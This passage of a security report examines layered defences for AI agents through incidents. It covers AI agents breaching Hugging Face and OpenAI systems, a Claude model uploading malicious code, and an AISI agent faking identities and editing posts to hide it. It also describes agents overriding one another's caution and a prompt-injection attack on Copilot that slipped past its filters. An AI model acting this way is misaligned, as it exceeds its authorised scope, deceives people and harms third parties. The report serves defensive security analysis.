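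4. **Assume that one layer works for the attacker.** This is harsher than switching it off. If the identity provider goes down, a cautious bank refuses all payments, but an intruder who controls the provider can obtain valid tokens. Staff should work out the largest possible loss for each compromised layer. With the enforcement point compromised, the bank's separate cap would still limit payments to new accounts to 50,000 euros a day.
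5. **Repeat the attacks and let the attacker learn.** The company should report success after one, ten and 100 attempts, and list the results for each kind of harm separately. A strong AI attacker and skilled people may find different weaknesses, so it is worth using both.

Rare failures take many tests to rule out. If $n$ independent attacks all fail, the true success rate is probably (with 95% confidence) below about

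$$\frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 attacks with no successes. AGENTCAP's zero successes in 949 attacked cases would be consistent with a true rate of up to 0.3%. The calculation also applies only to attacks like those in the test, so it gives no assurance about new kinds of attack.

Any change to the model, prompts, tools, permissions or policy can make the results outdated. Staff should write down each security guarantee with the conditions it depends on. "The agent can't pay an account that is not on file" holds only if the agent can't edit the file and has no other way to reach the bank. When staff gave the agent permission to correct suppliers' addresses, they broke the first condition without changing the payment rules. Adding a browser tool could break the second by giving the agent another way to reach the bank.

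The judge's vendor might switch to the same underlying model as the agent, which would make the two layers more alike without anyone in the accounts department noticing. The company should ask its vendors to announce such changes, and should run a short set of tests after each one. After a major model update, it should also test with new attacks written for that version, because the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor did, but the attacks CAISI designed for it still succeeded.

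## How layered defences failed in real incidents

OpenAI and Hugging Face each had several layers of control when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July, and OpenAI published a full report on 26 August.

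### A hard test with one way out

The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent exploits a software flaw and retrieves a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work to measure the most its models could do. The agents had no direct internet access, but Artifactory, the package store that supplied their software, did.

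GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the intrusion, but an internal research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained that model to persist with difficult tasks and work with other agents. Persistence was a problem because some of the tasks may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board in Artifactory.

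In a timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents had already worked out the right flag from public code. They expected the grader to check how they had obtained it, so they kept looking for a way round that check. The grader made no such check, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

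OpenAI also let three outside researchers examine its records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face.

### One credential for many jobs

Many of OpenAI's research jobs used the same credential to install packages from Artifactory. The agents also used it to leave notes for one another, which didn't require exploiting a security flaw. Because the agents shared a credential, they were harder to tell apart in Artifactory's logs.

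On 26 June, agents found a flaw in how Artifactory renewed tokens. They used it with the shared credential to obtain an administrator's token, then created their own administrator accounts. Over the following days they installed extensions that let them run commands inside Artifactory. The credential was meant for installing packages, but combined with one software flaw it gave them control of a service that many isolated jobs relied on.

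### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI's monitoring worked the next day, when a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find which services are listening. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. But the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

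OpenAI doesn't explain this advice. One plausible reason is that ExploitGym agents are supposed to attack software, so an alert about hostile behaviour could look like the test working as intended. A monitor for an agent with an unusual job needs to check whether the agent stays within the limits of that job. In this case, the agents were allowed to attack their assigned targets but not the network around them.

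The activity continued for another week, until it overloaded Artifactory late on 4 July. Responders then found an unauthorised account, the extensions and altered settings. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared credential from new jobs and blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator access. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and by 00:06 on 8 July agents had reached the internet through Artifactory again.

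Several people at OpenAI had known about parts of the problem. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other cases of agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. The responders of 27 June also identified the message board. But the leaders of the early July response did not know the board existed or how much communication between agents mattered. They repaired the store as if the problem were one specific flaw. If they had known that hundreds of agents could share whatever they discovered, they might have waited longer before restarting the tests.

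OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The company is still reviewing how its staff made these decisions.

### Tokens that anyone could pick up

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. It confirmed that the tokens were valid and could be used to upload material, then posted them on the message board for other agents. Agents in an unrelated training run had already found and used six exposed tokens in May.

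Hugging Face's systems accepted these bearer tokens because nobody had revoked them. The users had presumably published them by accident. If the tokens had been bound to their holders, the agents could not have used them.

Hugging Face could also have searched its public datasets for its own tokens and cancelled any it found. That might have missed some of the tokens in this incident, since OpenAI says the agent "reconstructed" them, which suggests they weren't stored in a form that a simple search would recognise.

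The incident involved services other than Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) reported in its updates to the first disclosure that the agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four services. They used one account as a relay and another to store data, and only read from the other two. They also took over a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left accessible without a login. This gave them a base outside OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks. They did not breach Modal's own platform.

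### The weekend of 11 to 13 July

The intrusion began early on Saturday 11 July, when an agent used one of the exposed accounts to upload a dataset designed to mislead the software that processes uploads. At 04:38 UTC, one of Hugging Face's servers processed the dataset and returned its own internal settings, which included passwords and keys. Within half an hour, an agent had posted some of them on the message board. That afternoon, a second flaw in the same software let agents run commands on a server, and they eventually did so on 41 servers.

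The agents needed few further software flaws, because each server they reached contained credentials for something else. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) counts 12 steps in the escalation, ten in which the agents read something and two in which they created new tokens from what they had read. Delinea sells software for managing credentials, so one would expect this interpretation from it, but the details come from Hugging Face's timeline.

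Three weaknesses made the escalation much worse:

- A storage component had permission to start new programs anywhere in its cluster, which is a group of machines managed together. No rule stopped it from starting programs with full control of a machine.
- One stored record contained 136 keys, so anyone who could read it got all of them at once.
- An internal connector used a single credential for many clusters, with full administrator rights on each. With that credential the agents became administrators of two clusters within one second.

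The keys included one for the company's private network and one for signing identity tokens. The agents used the network key to enrol their own devices 181 times. They could use the signing key to create their own valid tokens instead of stealing them.

OpenAI estimates that the agents went from running code on a single server to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Over the rest of the weekend, they copied private test material, including one 731-megabyte file, and downloaded four private code repositories. On 13 July they changed one repository and proposed an edit to its code, but the proposal was closed and the edit was never added to the product. The campaign ended that afternoon after four and a half days, and Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the whole period.

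Some agents noted that they were going too far. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". Another wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, but a different agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. A company that counts a model's good judgement as a layer of defence should therefore test whether messages from other agents can override that judgement.

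### How the two investigations met

Hugging Face's monitoring used a language model to sort security signals. The model correctly connected the signals from the attack, but trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) points out that the system failed to raise the alert's priority or call the on-call team. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

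All three of the OpenAI alerts described here, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, also fell on weekends, when agents work as fast as on any other day. OpenAI doesn't say whether the timing affected its response.

When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial language models, the models refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises other companies to test their investigation tools on real attack material before they need them.

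On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI, which did not yet suspect its own agents, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. Agents were now breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, separately from the attack on Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the shutdown, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of the machine beneath their container and created a new administrator account. They also solved their assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began. At its usual speed, the invoice agent could make about 40,000 calls in those five and a half hours.

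While tracing this activity, OpenAI's investigators found an outside account that the agents had used for storage. It contained Hugging Face credentials, so on 20 July they contacted Hugging Face. Three details then matched:

1. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation.
2. The address of OpenAI's Artifactory server appeared in Hugging Face's evidence.
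3. The same outside storage account appeared there too.

OpenAI recognised its role a week after the intrusion had ended, and only because agents had set off an alert by attacking something else. Hugging Face could see an attacker but not who was running it, while OpenAI had records of the agents but hadn't recognised what they were doing outside its own systems.

### Which layers failed and which held

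The identity layer failed differently at the two companies. Hugging Face's systems accepted valid tokens and keys from the wrong holder, while at OpenAI, Artifactory issued a valid token on the basis of a forged one. Delinea's argument that the agents never had to defeat an authentication control is therefore broadly fair for Hugging Face but not true of OpenAI.

Excessive permissions probably did the most harm. The agents first gained access to servers that process public datasets, which shouldn't have led to administrator rights elsewhere. According to trackr.live, an attacker who uses an overly broad permission is escalating privileges, even without exploiting another software flaw. The shared connector credential also caused a common-cause failure, because it removed the separation between clusters all at once.

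Some checks on individual actions worked. Hugging Face's list of approved web addresses blocked the agents' first attempts to make a server fetch secrets from elsewhere, but they got past it by having the server read its own files, which the list didn't cover. A rule about what Hugging Face's software build process may run stopped the agents when they tried to interfere with that process. At least one GPT-5.6 agent got no further because the credentials it had taken didn't permit it to list more of the cluster's contents.

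Replacing stolen keys may not have ended the danger immediately. Services that verify tokens often keep a copy of the public signing key. According to trackr.live, a service may keep accepting forged tokens until it refreshes that copy or the tokens expire. Few organisations know how long this takes for each of their services.

Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or published software. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with the tests. The damage was limited partly because of how the agents behaved. Delinea notes that whenever they issued a destructive command to the cloud provider, they used a setting that only simulates the result. They also read one database without changing it. An attacker who wanted to destroy or sell data could have done much more harm with the same access.

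OpenAI believes its newer monitoring, which examines models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. It also found that a review model used in its products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Both conclusions come from tests run after the incident, and OpenAI had improved its detection of this kind of behaviour during the investigation. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had stopped the run, and nobody did on 27 June.

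In July, SANS ISC advised readers to be sceptical of OpenAI's first account, because a story about a dangerously capable model can also serve as marketing. Hugging Face's logs and the outside researchers' work have since confirmed the main events. The evidence for OpenAI's explanation of its staff's decisions is still mostly OpenAI's own statements.

### Trusted integrations at Salesloft Drift

In August 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens from Salesloft without hijacking a model. Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites and connect to other services, such as Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Drift held a token for each connection so that it could work without asking anyone to log in again.

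According to Salesloft, attackers had access to its GitHub account between March and June, and later reached the cloud environment where they stole Drift tokens. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that the attackers used these tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August. They then searched the data for passwords and keys to other services. Google counted more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

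Each customer's Salesforce account received requests with a valid token from an application that the customer had approved. A customer could lose its data even if its employees' logins were secure, because the attackers didn't need them. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens, which ended that route but also disconnected every legitimate customer.

The invoice agent's company faces the same risk with the outside firm that verifies suppliers. If that firm keeps a long-lived token for the company's database, the database's security depends partly on how well the firm protects its own code. In the Drift incident, tokens tied to a key in protected hardware would have been harder to reuse elsewhere. Narrower permissions and a cap on exports would have limited the loss even if the attackers had controlled Drift itself.

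### A hostile email in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email and documents. Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, disclosed it in June 2025. Attackers did not need a stolen credential to exploit it.

An attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential files. Instructions in the email could then make Copilot include some of the confidential material in a web address, which the employee's browser would contact without the employee clicking on anything.

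Microsoft had several layers of defence against this attack. A classifier looked for prompt injections, a filter removed outside links from answers, and the browser could load images only from approved sites. Aim's researchers got past the classifier by wording the email as if it were meant for a person, past the filter by writing the link in a form it missed, and past the image restriction by sending the data through an approved Microsoft service. Each layer checked for a familiar form of attack, so the researchers could adjust their message until it no longer had that form.

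Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak weakness on its own servers and found no sign that anyone had used it against customers. EchoLeak therefore shows what could have happened, unlike the actual theft from Salesloft's customers.

Better authentication wouldn't have helped, because Copilot was the real assistant and the employee was entitled to read the files. A control based on the origin of data would have had a better chance. If software outside the model had recorded that a stranger's email influenced the answer, it could have blocked any automatic request to an outside address. Fides does this with labels, though the agent gets somewhat less useful work done as a result.

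### Claude models that took real systems for a simulation

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its own tests for similar behaviour. According to Delinea, it first found that three Claude models had gained access to three organisations' production systems, using techniques as basic as trying weak passwords. By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) attributes the incidents to a configuration mistake that connected the models to the internet, although Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

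Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. However, the models weren't trying to escape, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

The configuration mistake removed the network boundary and made the models' instructions false, which appears to have weakened two layers at once. A model told that everything around it is simulated has less reason to hold back when it finds a weak password, so the company can't count on the model's caution to make up for a missing boundary.

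A simple test could have found the mistake. Before each run, ordinary software in the test environment could try to connect to several outside addresses and cancel the run if any connection succeeded. The invoice agent's company should run the same kind of check on its simulated bank to make sure test payments can't reach the real one.

### The UK institute's 122 test runs

On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered that agents in one of its evaluations had been acting against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. The agents had to solve security challenges on two "cyber ranges", simulated networks built for practice attacks, so that AISI could compare a new range with an existing one.

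AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. No agent broke out of its sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

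Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. Such actions occurred in about 21% of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and about 3% of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages are poor estimates of how either model would behave elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort and the runs weren't independent. Later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left on GitHub.

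The task was also harder than AISI had intended. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the test's limits. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents with correct instructions did the same. It also can't be certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

General security monitoring raised the alert when it detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped every run within an hour, much faster than OpenAI's response on 19 July, but the behaviour had started on 25 July, three days before the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch these tests as they ran. It concluded that its original reasons for allowing open internet access were good, but that it had failed to reconsider this access quickly enough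 as models improved.

### The main failure points compared

The last column of the table separates the investigators' own judgements from inferences based on the facts they published. If an organisation changed a control after an incident, that counts as its own judgement, because the change implies that it found the old control inadequate.

| Case and failure | Layer | Sign that was available | Control that would have limited it | Whose judgement |
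|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: many jobs shared one package-store credential | Identity and limited authority | Agents' notes in the store from May | A separate, read-only credential for each job | OpenAI removed the shared credential; separate ones are an inference |
| OpenAI: the run continued after the alert of 27 June | Monitoring | A port sweep, traced to agents using a message board | A pause until staff have ruled out a breach | OpenAI |
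| OpenAI: the package store gave agents a route to the internet | Containment | Forbidden internet access that a team saw in late May | No indirect routes through shared services | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face: exposed user tokens still worked | Identity | Tokens in a public dataset | Automatic searches and revocation, or tokens bound to their holder | Inference |
| Hugging Face: one connector credential gave full control of many clusters | Limited authority | The connector's own permission settings | A separate credential with narrow rights for each cluster | Hugging Face admitted the error, according to Delinea; the control is an inference |
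| Hugging Face: the system connected the signals but called nobody | Monitoring | The connected signals | An automatic call to the on-call team | Hugging Face |
| Salesloft Drift: stolen tokens opened customers' accounts | Identity and limited authority | Large exports by an approved application | Holder-bound tokens, narrow permissions and export caps | Inference |
| EchoLeak: an outside email could steer an assistant with access to private files | Check on each action | A stranger's email among the sources of an answer | A block on outside requests after the assistant reads untrusted text | Inference |
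| Anthropic: a supposedly simulated test was connected to the internet | Containment | Evidence in the environment that the systems were real | A connection test before each run | Anthropic identified the sign; the control is an inference |
| AISI: agents with open internet access targeted real people | Containment and monitoring | Out-of-scope activity from 25 July, then traffic through Tor | Detailed network limits and monitoring during each run | AISI |
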